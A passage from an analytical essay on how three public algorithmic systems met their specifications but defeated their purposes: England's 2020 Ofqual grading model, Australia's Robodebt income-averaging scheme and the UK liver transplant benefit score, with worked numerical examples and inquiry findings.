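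This properly answers Ofqual's question, which was whether standardisation would widen the gaps. Ofqual says it did not intend the process to reduce existing inequalities. If a group had done badly from 2017 to 2019, the model could therefore pass the test by giving that group about equally poor results in 2020. Exams would probably have reproduced the gaps too, but in an exam, a student at a school with poor results can still do better than anyone there has before.

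The analysis also averaged errors, so a grade that was too low for one student cancelled out a grade that was too high for another. Ofqual found that its predictions for A level biology were less accurate at schools whose students had done worse in the past. It said this did not indicate disadvantage, because the estimates were unbiased, meaning that errors in the two directions balanced out. Errors may balance out across a school, but they cannot for a student who would have earned an A*, because that student can only get the right grade or one that is too low.

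Ofqual's tables contain a hint of what the averages hid. Ofqual measured how much of the variation in A level mathematics grades could be explained by students' backgrounds, their earlier results and some facts about their schools. The share rose from 28% in 2019 to 41% in 2020. Some increase was to be expected, because performance on the day of the exam no longer affected grades. But an increase would also be expected from a model that left students little room to do better or worse than these factors predicted. Ofqual's commentary on the table discusses only the gaps between groups.

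### The best student at a weak school

Specification testing, in which someone works out by hand what a rule implies for an invented case, would have exposed the problem in an afternoon. For example, a tester could imagine a school that has had no A* in a subject for three years. This year its class of 20 has one brilliant student and 19 who are similar to previous students. The tester would then work out whether the model could give the brilliant student an A*.

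The school's past share of A*s is zero, so its predicted share for 2020 is just the adjustment for GCSE results, $r(q-p)$, where $q-p$ is the improvement predicted from national rates and $r$ is the proportion of students with GCSE records. The improvement comes entirely from the brilliant student. If 45% of students with GCSEs like hers get an A* nationally, compared with 5% of students like the one she replaced, then $q-p$ is 40 percentage points divided by 20 students, or 2 percentage points. If $r$ is 0.9, the predicted share of A*s is 1.8%. The rounding rule requires half a student's share for an A*, which is 2.5% in a class of 20, so she gets an A.

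A larger class would not help her. In a class of $n$ students, she raises the predicted share by $r \times d / n$, where $d$ is the difference between her national chance of an A* and that of the student she replaced. She needs the share to reach $0.5/n$. The $n$ cancels, which leaves:

$$r \times d \ge 0.5$$

So however good her work is, and whatever her teachers say, she can't get an A* at this stage unless at least half of the students nationally with GCSE results like hers get one. The later national adjustment might still give her an A*, but only if the A* boundary fell far enough.

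Ofqual's board and the Secretary of State could have looked at this case in April and said whether they wanted this result. If not, they could have changed the rule or given such students a way to appeal. Ofqual could also have found out how common the case was by taking the students who got an A* in 2019 at schools with none in the previous three years, and counting how many of them the model would have given one. Its report breaks accuracy down by class size, schools' past results and missing GCSE records, but not for these students.

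### Consultation and warnings

The public consultation was unlikely to reveal the problem because the model was not finished when the consultation opened in April. The Department for Education told the UK Covid-19 Inquiry that 89% of respondents agreed with the aims of statistical standardisation, though only 45% of teachers' unions and representative groups did. Aims such as giving students the grades they would most likely have achieved are hard to oppose. Ofqual's decision, published in May, said that schools' past results would count for more than teachers' grades where this made correct grades more likely, but few readers could have worked out from this what would happen to a particular student.

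Outside statisticians might have stopped the model. In April the Royal Statistical Society, the professional body for British statisticians, offered Ofqual two of its fellows as advisers. Ofqual wanted them to sign a non-disclosure agreement. The Society thought this would stop them from commenting on the model for years, and the fellows did not join. Ofqual did have a panel of experts, which reassured the Department for Education. The Office for Statistics Regulation later found, in *Ensuring statistical models command public confidence*, that there had been "limited professional statistical consensus" on the method and that more technical challenge might have helped. It accepted that there was little time for this.

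The most specific warning came in July from Sir Jon Coles, a former director general at the Department for Education. According to The Independent's *Gavin Williamson and Ofqual warned of flaws in A-level results system*, Coles told Gavin Williamson, the Education Secretary, that the grades would be only 75% accurate and that hundreds of thousands risked being wrong. If he meant exact grades, his estimate was higher than the accuracy Ofqual had found in its own test, which was 61% for A levels and 63% for GCSEs even with perfect rankings.

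Coles's alternative model treated teachers' grades as evidence of whether a school's results would have improved. In emails from 20 July, since published by the Covid Inquiry, officials at the department pressed Ofqual for a rebuttal. One of them wanted to tell school leaders that the alternative would be no fairer than Ofqual's model and would hurt sponsored academies (state schools run by outside sponsors) while helping independent schools. Michelle Meadows, a senior official at Ofqual, replied with eight arguments against it, several of them good. But nobody in the exchange addressed Coles's estimate of how many grades would be wrong.

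Other warnings were vaguer or concerned a different risk. In early July the House of Commons Education Committee said that because calculated grades might be biased, standardisation would be "a crucial part of ensuring fairness" (quoted in Civil Service World, *DfE gives full backing to Ofqual over exam grade fiasco*). On 5 August Kate Green, Labour's education spokeswoman, wrote to Williamson on behalf of families who feared that an algorithm would set grades by a school's past results (press release published by Schools Week, 2021).

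Scotland, which has its own exam system, issued grades from a statistical model and withdrew them on 11 August after protests, two days before results day in England. Helen MacNamara, the deputy cabinet secretary at the time, told the Covid Inquiry that the Department for Education had known in July that the grades would be unfair. EdCentral reports that she "could not believe" the same thing happened in England a week after Scotland.

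Accounts differ on how much ministers knew. The schools minister met Ofqual weekly, and officials saw drafts or summaries of what Ofqual planned to publish. But Whieldon reported in August 2020 that Williamson said his department never got the detailed results before schools did, and that Ofqual had "constantly reassured" it when it asked whether the system was fair. According to Tes, Coles told the Covid Inquiry in October 2025 that Williamson had said to him in July 2020 that Coles might be right but that it was too late to do anything. Williamson said he did not recall this.

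### The withdrawal

On 17 August, four days after the A level results, the government and Ofqual abandoned the calculated grades. Students got the grade their teachers had submitted, or the calculated grade if it was higher. The same rule applied to GCSE students, whose results were due three days later. Wales and Northern Ireland also went back to teachers' grades.

Williamson said at the time that the department had begun asking questions over the weekend, when it saw "a number of outliers, that just didn't actually make sense". A few days of looking at individual results had thus revealed problems that months of testing had missed. The Office for Statistics Regulation found that the UK's four exam regulators had checked their output thoroughly, but mostly in aggregate, and that people had reviewed few individual results before they were released. It considered the public's concern over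 grades far below teachers' predictions "predictable", and thought that quality assurance should have covered such cases.

The regulators had expected appeals to deal with any problems, but in England this could not have worked as planned. In a direction in March, the Secretary of State had asked for appeals that focused on whether the process used the right data and was correctly applied. Those checks are verification. The brilliant student would have lost her appeal because the boards had used the right data and applied the formula correctly. She needed someone to decide that the formula was wrong for her, but the appeals process was not meant for that.

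The Office for Statistics Regulation accepts that attainment gaps did not widen, and treats the belief that the model had disadvantaged poorer students as a perception that did much to cause the public anger. That is fair as a statement about averages. But the formula did limit the best students at schools with poor results, and group averages do not show that those students were wrong to complain.

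### What can be said for the model

Ofqual was right not to take teachers' grades at face value. Meadows points out in her July email that the grades were most inflated at grade B in A levels and grade 4 in GCSEs. If schools had really expected to improve, it would be odd for so much of the improvement to fall at one grade boundary. Ofqual also knew from talking to teachers that some schools had added one grade to every prediction, and that others had submitted only A*s and As after years of getting the full range of grades. Schools that had used past results to keep their predictions realistic had students who stood to lose from any system that trusted everyone's predictions equally.

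Meadows had one piece of evidence that came from neither teachers nor past results, the National Reference Test, which a sample of students at just over 300 schools takes every year in English and mathematics. Ofqual uses it to see whether national standards are changing. Schools' calculated GCSE grades agreed with their students' test results better than the teachers' grades did. This supports the model at the level of whole schools, in two subjects. Meadows conceded that Coles could argue that combining teachers' grades with statistics would do better still, but nobody could check this because his model had not been built.

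The replacement therefore had victims of its own. Schools that had added a grade across the board now kept it, while students at more careful schools had to compete with theirs for university places. Meadows's figures give the average inflation in A level predictions by type of school:

| Type of school | Inflation, in grades |
|---|---|
| Secondary modern | 0.64 |
| Further education college | 0.51 |
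| Comprehensive | 0.49 |
| Independent | 0.45 |
| City academy | 0.45 |
| Free school | 0.44 |
| Selective state school | 0.38 |
| Sixth-form college | 0.37 |

The figures do not support the official's suspicion about independent schools, at least for A levels, because those schools had inflated their grades no more than city academies. Sixth-form colleges, which had inflated theirs the least, probably did badly both under the model and when teachers' grades replaced it. Their classes were larger, so they gained little from the small-class rule, and they had the least to gain from the switch to teachers' grades.

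All four UK nations used different models and had to abandon them, which also counts in Ofqual's favour. The Office for Statistics Regulation concluded that winning public confidence in any model was always going to be extremely difficult. It found that the teams had acted with honesty and integrity, and declined to judge whether any of them had performed well or badly.

### What had officials intended?

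People who were involved still disagree about what the purpose was. Whether this was a case of divergence depends on the answer, because divergence means that a system meets its specification but defeats its purpose.

Williamson's account is roughly that the model did not do what officials had asked for. According to the BBC article *Former education secretary expresses regret over school Covid policy*, he told the Covid Inquiry that it was "quite clearly wrong". His direction partly supports this account. In it, he asked for results based on schools' judgements of their students' ability, and said that the government's key aim was to let students move on to the next stage of their lives. But for large classes, the only information the model used from teachers was their ranking of students.

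This account is doubtful because Ofqual had announced in May that past results would outweigh teachers' grades, and in July the department's officials were looking for arguments to defend the model. Williamson also told the inquiry that the department had "always understood" that some students would not get the grades they deserved.

The opposite view is that the model did what ministers asked. The Education Committee took this view when it criticised Ofqual for not raising wider concerns about fairness, saying that Ofqual "simply followed the ministerial direction and hoped for the best". Ofqual was legally required only to take the direction into account, but on 1 April its board decided to follow it. The model did keep national results fairly close to those of earlier years.

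Neither account explains why ministers defended the distribution of grades until 13 August and gave it up on the 17th. It seems more likely that they and Ofqual had aims that could not all be met, and did not decide in advance which mattered most. This problem was known early on. Before Williamson issued his direction, Ofqual's chief regulator warned that calculated grades would conflict with the regulator's statutory objectives. The April paper for Ofqual's advisers weighed leniency towards students against the credibility of their grades, and recommended a method that would let Ofqual manage the level of leniency "actively and knowingly".

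Ofqual knowingly managed how lenient grades were nationally, and the direction allowed some leniency. But nobody seems to have shown ministers the harm the requirement would do in terms they could judge, such as an A* student being given an A. When ministers saw such cases, they decided almost at once that the harm was too great.

This explanation is incomplete. The conflict between national results and individual students would have existed under any model, but Ofqual chose to hold each school to its own record. The brilliant student lost her A* because of that choice, and a different model could have given it to her without changing the national total. On this point the model does look like a case of divergence, because it followed its specification exactly but defeated Ofqual's first aim, which was to give students their most likely grades.

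### If England has to cancel exams again

In January 2021, after the government cancelled exams for a second year, Williamson announced that "we will put our trust in teachers rather than algorithms". The Office for Statistics Regulation quotes this as a sign that public bodies may now avoid statistical models even where they would be useful.

England's contingency plan takes the same approach. In guidance introduced for the 2023 exams, Ofqual and the Department for Education ask schools to assess students under exam-like conditions during the course and to keep the work. If the exams can't go ahead, teachers can base their grades on that work. Each student would then have evidence of their own that someone else can check, which was missing in 2020. This does not by itself make strict and generous schools grade alike, which was the main reason Ofqual wanted a model.

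## Australia's Robodebt scheme: averaged income in place of actual income

The Australian officials who designed Robodebt had an easier problem than Ofqual, because the facts they needed existed. By law, a person's benefit depended on what they earned each fortnight, and payslips or employers' records could usually supply that figure. The officials used an estimate instead, because it was much cheaper to get.

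"Robodebt" is the popular name for a programme that the Department of Human Services (DHS) started in 2015 to recover overpaid benefits. DHS paid the benefits, and the Department of Social Services (DSS) was responsible for the policy and law behind them. Most of the public record comes from a royal commission, Australia's highest form of public inquiry. The commission heard 115 witnesses, according to The New Daily (2023), and its *Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023) contains its findings and 57 recommendations.

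### From fortnights to years

The Social Security Act 1991 bases benefits on actual fortnightly income so that people get help when they need it. Someone who earns nothing in a fortnight can get a full payment even if they earned well earlier in the year. The tax office's records are much less detailed, because employers report only what they paid each person over a period, and they can give that period as the whole financial year.

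DHS had compared the two sets of records for years, but it treated a mismatch only as a reason to open a file. According to the Commission's overview, reproduced in *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023), DHS reviewed about 20,000 files a year, choosing those most likely to involve large overpayments. A compliance officer checked each file, contacted the person and, if the mismatch remained, required the employer to supply detailed pay information.

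Under Robodebt, DHS could raise a debt without any of that. The overview and the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) describe roughly these steps:

1. DHS compared the income in the tax office's records with what the person had reported while on benefit.
2. If the figures differed, DHS asked the person to explain the difference online.
3. If the person did not reply, could not explain the difference or agreed with the tax office's figure, the system spread that income evenly over the fortnights in the employer's stated period, which was often the whole year.
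4. The system recalculated the benefit for each fortnight using the averaged income. DHS demanded back anything it had paid above that amount, often with a 10% penalty.

People had to disprove the debt, sometimes with evidence from five years earlier, even though DHS's website had told them they needed to keep payslips for only six months.

### A debt from truthful reports

An example with an invented and much simplified benefit shows what averaging does. Suppose the full benefit is A$600 a fortnight, and a claimant loses 50 cents of it for every dollar earned above A$200. If $y$ is the fortnight's income, the benefit is:

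$$B(y) = \max\bigl(0,\; 600 - 0.5 \times \max(0,\; y - 200)\bigr)$$

A person earns A$2,000 in each of 13 fortnights, then loses the job and claims benefit for the other 13, truthfully reporting no income. The person receives A$600 a fortnight, or A$7,800 in total, and owes nothing. The year's earnings are A$26,000, an average of A$1,000 a fortnight.

| Per fortnight | 13 fortnights in work | 13 fortnights on benefit |
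|---|---|---|
| Actual income | A$2,000 | A$0 |
| Benefit due on actual income | A$0 | A$600 |
| Benefit paid | A$0 | A$600 |
| Averaged income | A$1,000 | A$1,000 |
| Benefit due on averaged income | A$200 | A$200 |
| Supposed overpayment | none | A$400 |

The supposed debt is 13 × A$400, or A$5,200, and the penalty raises it to A$5,720. The initial comparison of records does not protect this person either, because the tax office has A$26,000 of income on record and DHS has none. The mismatch is as large as it can be, even though nobody has made a mistake.

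Two separate errors produce the debt. The first is treating the benefit due on average income as the average of the benefits due each fortnight. The true entitlements are A$0 and A$600, which average A$300, but the benefit on the average income of A$1,000 is only A$200. The two differ because the benefit stops falling once it reaches zero, at an income of A$1,400 a fortnight. The last A$600 of each wage therefore does not reduce the benefit, but averaging moves that money into fortnights where it does. Over 26 fortnights, the A$100 difference adds up to A$2,600.

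The other A$2,600 arises because the system used the invented income to reduce the benefit in one half of the year but ignored the benefit that the same income would have brought in the other half. If the person really had earned A$1,000 every fortnight, they could have claimed A$200 in each of the 13 fortnights when they were in fact working and claimed nothing.

Averaging can also hide real debts. Suppose someone on benefit all year earns A$400 in every second fortnight and reports none of it. They have been overpaid by A$100 in each of those 13 fortnights, or A$1,300 in all. Their average income is A$200 a fortnight, which is just low enough for the full benefit, so the debt calculated from that average is zero.

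Averaging works when earnings are steady or when the employer's dates are exact. If the employer in the first example had reported the dates of the 13 fortnights worked, the system would have put A$2,000 in each of them and nothing in the rest, and there would have been no debt. Whether the system calculated a debt so depended partly on how carefully an employer had filled in a form years earlier.

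People who move on and off benefits don't typically have steady earnings. Peter Whiteford, a professor of social policy who analysed departmental data for the Commission, writes in an Austaxpolicy article that averaging is especially unsuitable for students, because the tax and academic years don't coincide. He also found averaging completely inconsistent with social security policy since the 1980s. He had warned about it in 2017, when he thought "they can't possibly have done that", as he recalls in ANU Reporter's *Income averaging key source of mistaken Robodebt debts*.

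### The savings target

The government elected in 2013 had made budget control a priority, and officials in DHS's compliance branch were under pressure to carry out more reviews. They proposed to review 866,857 possible overpayments from three financial years. According to the overview in *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings*, the proposal to Cabinet estimated gross savings of A$1.1 billion from these reviews. The whole package of welfare measures was supposed to save A$1.7 billion over five years.

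At the old method's rate of 20,000 files a year, the 866,857 reviews would have taken more than 43 years. The A$1.1 billion works out at only about A$1,270 per review, which left little to pay an officer to telephone employers. The designers therefore tried to remove staff from the process altogether. They left the compliance division's telephone number off the letters so that people would have to reply online.

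The savings target worked as a binding constraint on the design, although nobody wrote it into the software. Without it, DHS could have kept checking actual income and recovered less money. According to the Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the report*, the Commission concluded that Kathryn Campbell, the head of DHS, knew the government could not make the promised savings without averaging.

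The target was also unrealistic, for much the same reason that the debts were wrong. Officials assumed that hundreds of thousands of mismatches meant a great deal of overpaid money, but as the example shows, a mismatch can occur without any overpayment. DHS had also already reviewed 20,000 files for each year, and those reviews had probably found most of the recoverable money. DHS eventually had to accept that it would never reach the promised savings.

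### How averaging dropped out of the proposal

In June 2014, DHS compliance officials wrote that legislation was not a barrier, because a section of the Act allowed them to average income. That section allows averaging only in the circumstances it lists. The officials were not lawyers, and the Commission found no evidence that they knew at the time that their plan was unlawful.

DSS sought advice from its in-house lawyers, who said in November 2014 that a debt calculated from averaged annual income might not be consistent with the legislation. The same month, a policy adviser warned that the amount might be wrong. According to LSJ's *Crude, cruel and unlawful*, there is no evidence that DSS passed this advice to DHS at the time. DSS raised the problem in January 2015, when DHS was preparing a brief for ministers.

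In response, according to the Attorney-General's Department's summary, a senior DHS official, Mark Withnell, revised the draft brief to remove every reference to "smoothing", "averaging" or "apportioning", along with the need for new legislation. DSS had the point about legislation restored, so ministers could read in the final brief that the law would have to change, but they could not easily see that averaging was the reason. Scott Morrison, then Minister for Social Services and later Prime Minister, signed the brief on 20 February 2015, authorising officials to develop the plan.

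Within two weeks, the point about legislation was missing again from the budget proposal that DHS drafted for Cabinet. The proposal stated that no legislation was needed and that officials would assess income and calculate overpayments as before. It did not mention averaging. Cabinet's Expenditure Review Committee approved it on 25 March, as part of one of 51 proposals from the social services portfolio.

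To pass new legislation, the government would have had to ask Parliament to retrospectively change the basis on which people had received benefits years before. The Commission thought this would certainly have met opposition. A parliamentary debate would have amounted to validation, because members would have had to say whether they wanted benefits to depend on a person's annual income.

### What DHS tested

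Officials had already run two useful tests before Cabinet approved the scheme: the legal check of the calculation and a comparison of averaged debts with debts calculated by hand. According to the Attorney-General's Department's summary, DHS found in 2014 that just over 95% of the averaged debts differed from the manual figure.

That number would include a debt that was wrong by only one dollar, and it does not show how large the errors were, which way they went or how many people owed nothing. It was still a good reason to find out. DHS had thousands of manually reviewed files with pay details from employers, so it could have answered all three questions from a sample. Even 200 files would have been enough for a first look. If one averaged debt in ten belonged to someone who owed nothing, the sample would contain about 20 such people.

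A comparison using only reviewed files would probably have made the scheme look better than it was. DHS had chosen those files because they were likely to contain overpayments, while Robodebt would mostly deal with files DHS had not chosen.

Officials could also have worked through cases with uneven earnings, which takes no data. One way is a metamorphic test, in which the tester keeps a person's annual income the same but moves pay from one fortnight to another. Under the Act, this can change the benefit due by thousands of dollars. But if the employer's stated period is the whole year, the averaged income stays the same, so the calculation can't be following the Act.

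DHS ran a pilot in May and June 2015, with 1,000 people in the first phase and 1,600 in the second. Staff carried it out because the online system was not ready. About 60% of the people did not respond when DHS tried to contact them, far more than officials had assumed when they drew up the budget. This mattered because the system would average the income of anyone who did not reply. Officials drafted a brief on the pilot for Campbell, but according to a November 2015 email, Withnell said it would not go to her. The Commission could not tell why. Campbell may have heard the results orally and preferred not to have them in writing, or officials may have been afraid to give her bad news.

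Some staff could see the problem in the files they handled. Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer, complained in early 2016 that the process did not gather the information needed to calculate a debt properly. She took her concerns to her supervisor and director, and a year later to Campbell.

DHS fully opened the online system in September 2016, before anyone had properly evaluated the pilot, and went from a trial with about 1,000 people to sending 20,000 letters a week. It had planned to test the screens with users in 2017, after the launch. By 27 January 2017 it had raised debts based on averaged income against 99,404 people, or 76% of those who had been through the online system.

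### "Always been used"

DHS mainly defended averaging by saying that it was not new. Two of the officials who developed the scheme told the Commission that averaging had "always been used" to calculate debts, and that it complied with the Act because dividing an annual income produces a fortnightly amount. After the press began reporting wrong debts in late 2016, DHS repeatedly said that it averaged income only as a last resort. Morrison testified that officials had told him averaging was an established practice and a "foundational way" in which DHS worked.

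The argument from past practice is partly right, and the Commission accepted that averaging is not unlawful in itself. According to the Attorney-General's Department's summary, DHS had seldom used averaging before Robodebt, and when it did, the person had usually agreed to it and other information suggested that the result would be reliable. Dividing the year's total by 26 is sensible if a claimant confirms that they earned the same wage all year. But under Robodebt, DHS averaged income without any evidence that it had been steady. The Commission rejected as untrue Morrison's account of what he was told.

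The defence that averaging was a "last resort" is weaker. Before Robodebt, compliance officers asked employers for pay details when a claimant could not explain a mismatch, but Robodebt left this step out. The system also averaged the income of people who had replied. Some logged on and confirmed the annual figure because it was correct, without any warning that DHS would then use it to raise a debt against them. Most people in a pilot had not responded, so officials should have expected averaging to be the usual outcome.

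DHS also defended the accuracy of its letters, announcing that about 80% of those sent between July and December 2016 had ended in a debt. Critics called the other 20% an error rate. Neither figure measured accuracy, because the 80% included debts calculated from averaged income, whether or not people owed them. If DHS had written only to people like the one in the worked example and none of them had replied, all of its letters would have ended in a debt.

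Ministers went on quoting figures of this kind. At a press conference on the Commission's report, the minister Bill Shorten read out its finding that Stuart Robert, a minister formerly responsible for the scheme, had cited statistics on the accuracy of debts "which he knew could not be right" (Department of Social Services' *Minister Shorten press conference at Parliament House, Canberra*).

### Why it took until 2019 to stop

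The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who handles complaints about government agencies, began an investigation in January 2017. DSS gave the Ombudsman a new in-house legal opinion that supported averaging as a last resort but cited no law or court decision. When the Ombudsman asked for earlier advice, DSS handed over the 2014 opinion and said DHS had since changed the process to let people correct the tax office's figures. The Commission found this untrue, because people were always going to have that opportunity. In April 2017 the Ombudsman concluded that the system was operating in line with the law.

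External lawyers repeatedly reached the opposite view, according to The Mandarin's *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report*. In July 2017 the barrister Peter Hanks told a conference of administrative lawyers that averaging was unlawful, and a DHS lawyer attending sent Campbell a summary. In March 2019 the government's own solicitors advised that a court challenge to the scheme did not appear hopeless. In September 2019 the Solicitor-General advised that averaged tax data could not, without further evidence, show that anyone had been overpaid. DSS's lawyers had raised essentially the same problem almost five years earlier.

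In November 2019 the government stopped raising debts solely from averaged income and conceded a test case in the Federal Court, which declared the calculation unlawful. The New Daily reports that DHS had by then wrongly recovered more than A$750 million from 381,000 people. The scheme affected more than 500,000 people, according to the Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*. Several people who had received debt notices died by suicide, and the Commission found that neither department responded to these deaths by reviewing the scheme as a whole.

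### Compensation and responsibility

The government settled a class action in 2020. TRT World's *Australia to pay $310 million to victims* lists more than A$720 million in refunds, A$400 million in cancelled demands and A$112 million in compensation, for about 400,000 people. The claimants appealed after the Commission uncovered new evidence, and in September 2025 the government agreed to pay a further A$475 million.

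Justice Jonathan Beach of the Federal Court approved this second settlement on 23 June 2026, according to SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026). About 125,000 registered claimants will receive an average of A$3,800 each. With legal and other costs, the settlement comes to A$548.5 million, the largest for a class action in Australian history. SBS News puts the total cost of the scheme to the government at more than A$2.4 billion. That exceeds the A$1.7 billion the whole package was supposed to save, although part of it is money DHS should never have collected and so is not a loss.

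In August 2026, after the approval, the company that had funded the class action went to the appeals court over its own payout (Caulfield, 2026, *Robodebt class action funder goes to appeals court over payout*). The government was also preparing legislation to exempt the compensation from tax and income tests, according to AAP News' *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free*. Without an exemption, the payments might have reduced the benefits of people who were still claiming them.

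The Commission referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission, which reported in March 2026. It found that Withnell had engaged in serious corrupt conduct by intentionally misleading DSS officials while they were preparing the Cabinet proposal, and that Serena Wilson, a senior DSS official, had done so by intentionally misleading the Ombudsman. It cleared the other four, including Morrison and Campbell, of corrupt conduct. It did not refer anyone for prosecution, because it did not have enough admissible evidence to prove an offence by Withnell or Wilson beyond reasonable doubt.

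Several of the Robodebt Royal Commission's recommendations would make it harder to leave a failed test out of a budget proposal. The commission recommended that every proposal state whether it needs new legislation to be lawful, and that any legal advice on this go to Cabinet ministers with the proposal. It also recommended that departments document the assumptions behind promised savings, and that agencies that automate decisions publish their rules so that independent experts can examine them. The National Anti-Corruption Commission reports that the government has carried out the recommendations on the budget process. Of these, the requirement to attach legal advice is probably the most useful, because the 2015 proposal already contained a statement about legislation that was wrong.

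## The UK's liver allocation score and its five-year horizon

A system that sends donated livers where they will add the most years of life has to predict how long each patient would live with a transplant and without one. The UK has had such a system since March 2018, when NHS Blood and Transplant, the public body that manages organ donation, replaced regional allocation with a national ranking. According to NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme*, the change was expected to yield more years of life from donated livers and reduce deaths among people waiting for one.

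The score predicts survival only over the next five years, so a 30-year-old who would live another four decades with a new liver gets credit for five years at most, the same limit as a 65-year-old. Critics say this pushes younger patients down the list. The limit does leave out the later years those patients could gain, but much of the disadvantage that researchers have measured comes from a different part of the calculation.

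### How the scheme ranks patients

The ranking applies to livers from donors who died by brain-stem criteria. Patients who would die within days without a transplant come first, followed by a few other priority groups. Most of the remaining adults then compete on a Transplant Benefit Score. The scheme's policy document, NHS Blood and Transplant's *Deceased Donor Liver Distribution and Allocation* (2025), defines this as the patient's expected survival with the liver on offer minus their expected survival without a transplant. The patient with the highest score gets the first offer. In symbols:

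$$TBS = \int_0^H S_1(t)\,dt - \int_0^H S_0(t)\,dt$$

$S_1(t)$ is the probability that the patient is still alive $t$ days after receiving this liver, and $S_0(t)$ is the same probability without a transplant. The horizon $H$ is five years, or 1,826 days. Each integral is the area under a survival curve, which equals the average number of days the patient would live out of the next 1,826. The score is the difference between the two areas. The maximum score is 1,826, for a patient certain to live five years with the liver and to die today without it.

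The policy document does not mention the five-year limit. It does list all 22 inputs:

| Applies to | Inputs |
|---|---|
| All patients | Age, disease group, year of registration, whether in hospital, kidney support, previous abdominal surgery, fluid in the abdomen, and blood tests for creatinine, bilirubin, sodium, albumin and clotting |
| Patients with liver cancer only | Hepatitis C, number of tumours, size of the largest, highest level of a tumour marker |
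| Donor | Age, cause of death, type of donor, diabetes, blood group match, whether the liver is suitable for splitting |

Narayanan, Wang and colleagues argue in *Does the UK's liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?* that public explanations of the score focus too much on lists of inputs like this one. They think the quantity an algorithm predicts often matters more for fairness than its inputs do.

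About one liver in ten, chosen at random, bypasses the score and goes to a separate list, ordered by waiting time, for people with "variant syndromes". Their illness may be unbearable but not immediately life-threatening. One such patient describes an itch so constant that sleeping or holding down a job was impossible, in testimony published with PSC Support's *NLOS Review* (2025), a joint response by seven patient groups. So the designers accepted that a transplant can be worth having for reasons other than survival, but they provided for this by setting some livers aside rather than changing the score.

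### One liver, two patients

Suppose two patients, aged 62 and 30, have equally severe liver disease. The figures below are invented and show how many years each patient would live, on average, within each five-year period after the offer.

| Period | Older, with transplant | Older, without | Younger, with transplant | Younger, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Years 1–5 | 4.4 | 0.7 | 4.4 | 2.4 |
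| Years 6–10 | 3.6 | 0 | 4.1 | 0.6 |
| Years 11–15 | 2.6 | 0 | 3.9 | 0.1 |
| Years 16–20 | 1.6 | 0 | 3.6 | 0 |

Adding up the differences gives each patient's benefit at four possible horizons:

| Horizon | Older patient gains | Younger patient gains | First offer goes to |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 3.7 years | 2.0 years | Older |
| 10 years | 7.3 years | 5.5 years | Older |
| 15 years | 9.9 years | 9.3 years | Older |
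| 20 years | 11.5 years | 12.9 years | Younger |

With the five-year limit, the older patient scores about 1,350 days and the younger about 730. The score fully reflects that the older patient would soon die without the liver, but it leaves out the younger patient's advantage of still being alive in twenty years.

In this example, the order reverses only when the horizon is longer than 15 years. Doubling the limit from five years to ten would slightly increase the older patient's lead, from 1.7 years to 1.8. With other figures, the order would reverse at a shorter or longer horizon, or never.

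### Why younger patients score lower

The first row of the example is close to real estimates. In 2024 transplant researchers, whose study PSC Support quotes, modelled the scores of patients assessed at the Edinburgh transplant unit between 2002 and 2023. Of 2,093 patients with chronic liver disease, 1,808 had complete records and were ill enough to join the waiting list. Patients normally need a score of at least 49 on UKELD, a measure of severity based on blood tests, to join. The researchers combined these 1,808 records with synthetic data and compared two age groups.

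| Median | Aged 25–49 | Aged 60 or over |
|---|---|---|
| Severity (UKELD) | 56 | 56 |
| Predicted survival without a transplant | 861 days | 263 days |
| Predicted survival with a transplant | 1,573 days | 1,599 days |
| Transplant Benefit Score | 706 | 1,317 |

Older patients could reach a score that would probably bring a liver offer while their disease was still too mild for the waiting list. Many younger patients needed a UKELD above 60, which indicates very severe disease, to reach such a score. The American and Eurotransplant systems did not favour either age group.

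The two age groups differ by 26 days in predicted survival with a transplant and by 598 days without one, so almost the whole gap in scores comes from the model of survival on the waiting list. The five-year horizon excludes longer-term differences in survival after a transplant that would otherwise offset this gap. Narayanan and colleagues point out that cutting the curves off at five years leaves nearly every group with about four and a half years after a transplant, so the score mostly measures how soon a patient would die without one. They call this ironic because the new system's supposed advantage over the old was that it took survival after the transplant into account.

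Palak Trivedi, a liver specialist in Birmingham, told the Financial Times in 2023 that patients under 45 could not score high enough for priority, "no matter how ill". The five-year horizon alone can't cause that. If the model predicted that a young patient would die within a month, the patient would still score about 1,540, higher than three-quarters of the older patients in the Edinburgh study. A very ill young patient who scores low must do so because the model predicts they will survive the wait. The study's finding is also milder than Trivedi's claim, since it implies that some young patients with very severe disease do reach high scores.

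The model may be right, because a 65-year-old is probably frailer than a 30-year-old with the same blood results. But survival without a transplant is hard to predict from waiting-list records, because people who get worse tend to receive a transplant and leave the list, and nobody learns how long they would have lived without one. If surgeons used to act quickly when young patients deteriorated, few of those patients would have died waiting, and a model fitted to the records could wrongly predict that young patients can safely wait. The Edinburgh researchers warn that such biases, along with short follow-up, might make the predictions inaccurate.

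### Patients with liver cancer

A second problem, unrelated to the horizon, was that the model predicted that a patient with liver cancer would survive longer without a transplant than an otherwise identical patient who did not have cancer. Attia, Rowe and Harrison (2023) raised the issue in a letter to The Lancet, *Implausible algorithm output in UK liver transplantation allocation scheme*. According to Narayanan and colleagues, patients with cancer rarely received livers through the score in its first three years.

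The score uses one set of models for patients with cancer and another for everyone else, fitted to different data. Narayanan and colleagues suggest that the cancer patients in the data may have been younger or healthier in other ways. The use of separate models would also explain why the problem was hard to see. Neither set has a coefficient for having cancer, so a statistician could check every coefficient and find nothing odd. The effect appears only when somebody runs the same patient through both sets.

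A good score could rank many cancer patients low because their livers still work, but it should not treat the cancer as protective. *Survival benefit of liver transplantation for patients with/without HCC* (2023), a study of American data on hepatocellular carcinoma, the main type of liver cancer, found that patients with cancer more often have better liver function than patients without it, and that most patients without cancer gain more from a transplant. It also found that patients with cancer die sooner on the waiting list than similar patients without it.

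Prasad, Hakeem and colleagues (2023), in *UK liver transplantation allocation algorithm*, replied to the Lancet letter from two transplant centres, Leeds and King's College Hospital in London. A reader's comment under the essay by Narayanan and colleagues summarises the defence in that reply: young people with cancer have more stable livers, and they do badly after an early transplant because the cancer returns. The first point is about average patients, so it doesn't address a comparison of two patients with the same liver function. The second is a reason to predict shorter survival after a transplant, but not longer survival without one.

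### The simulation and the warning

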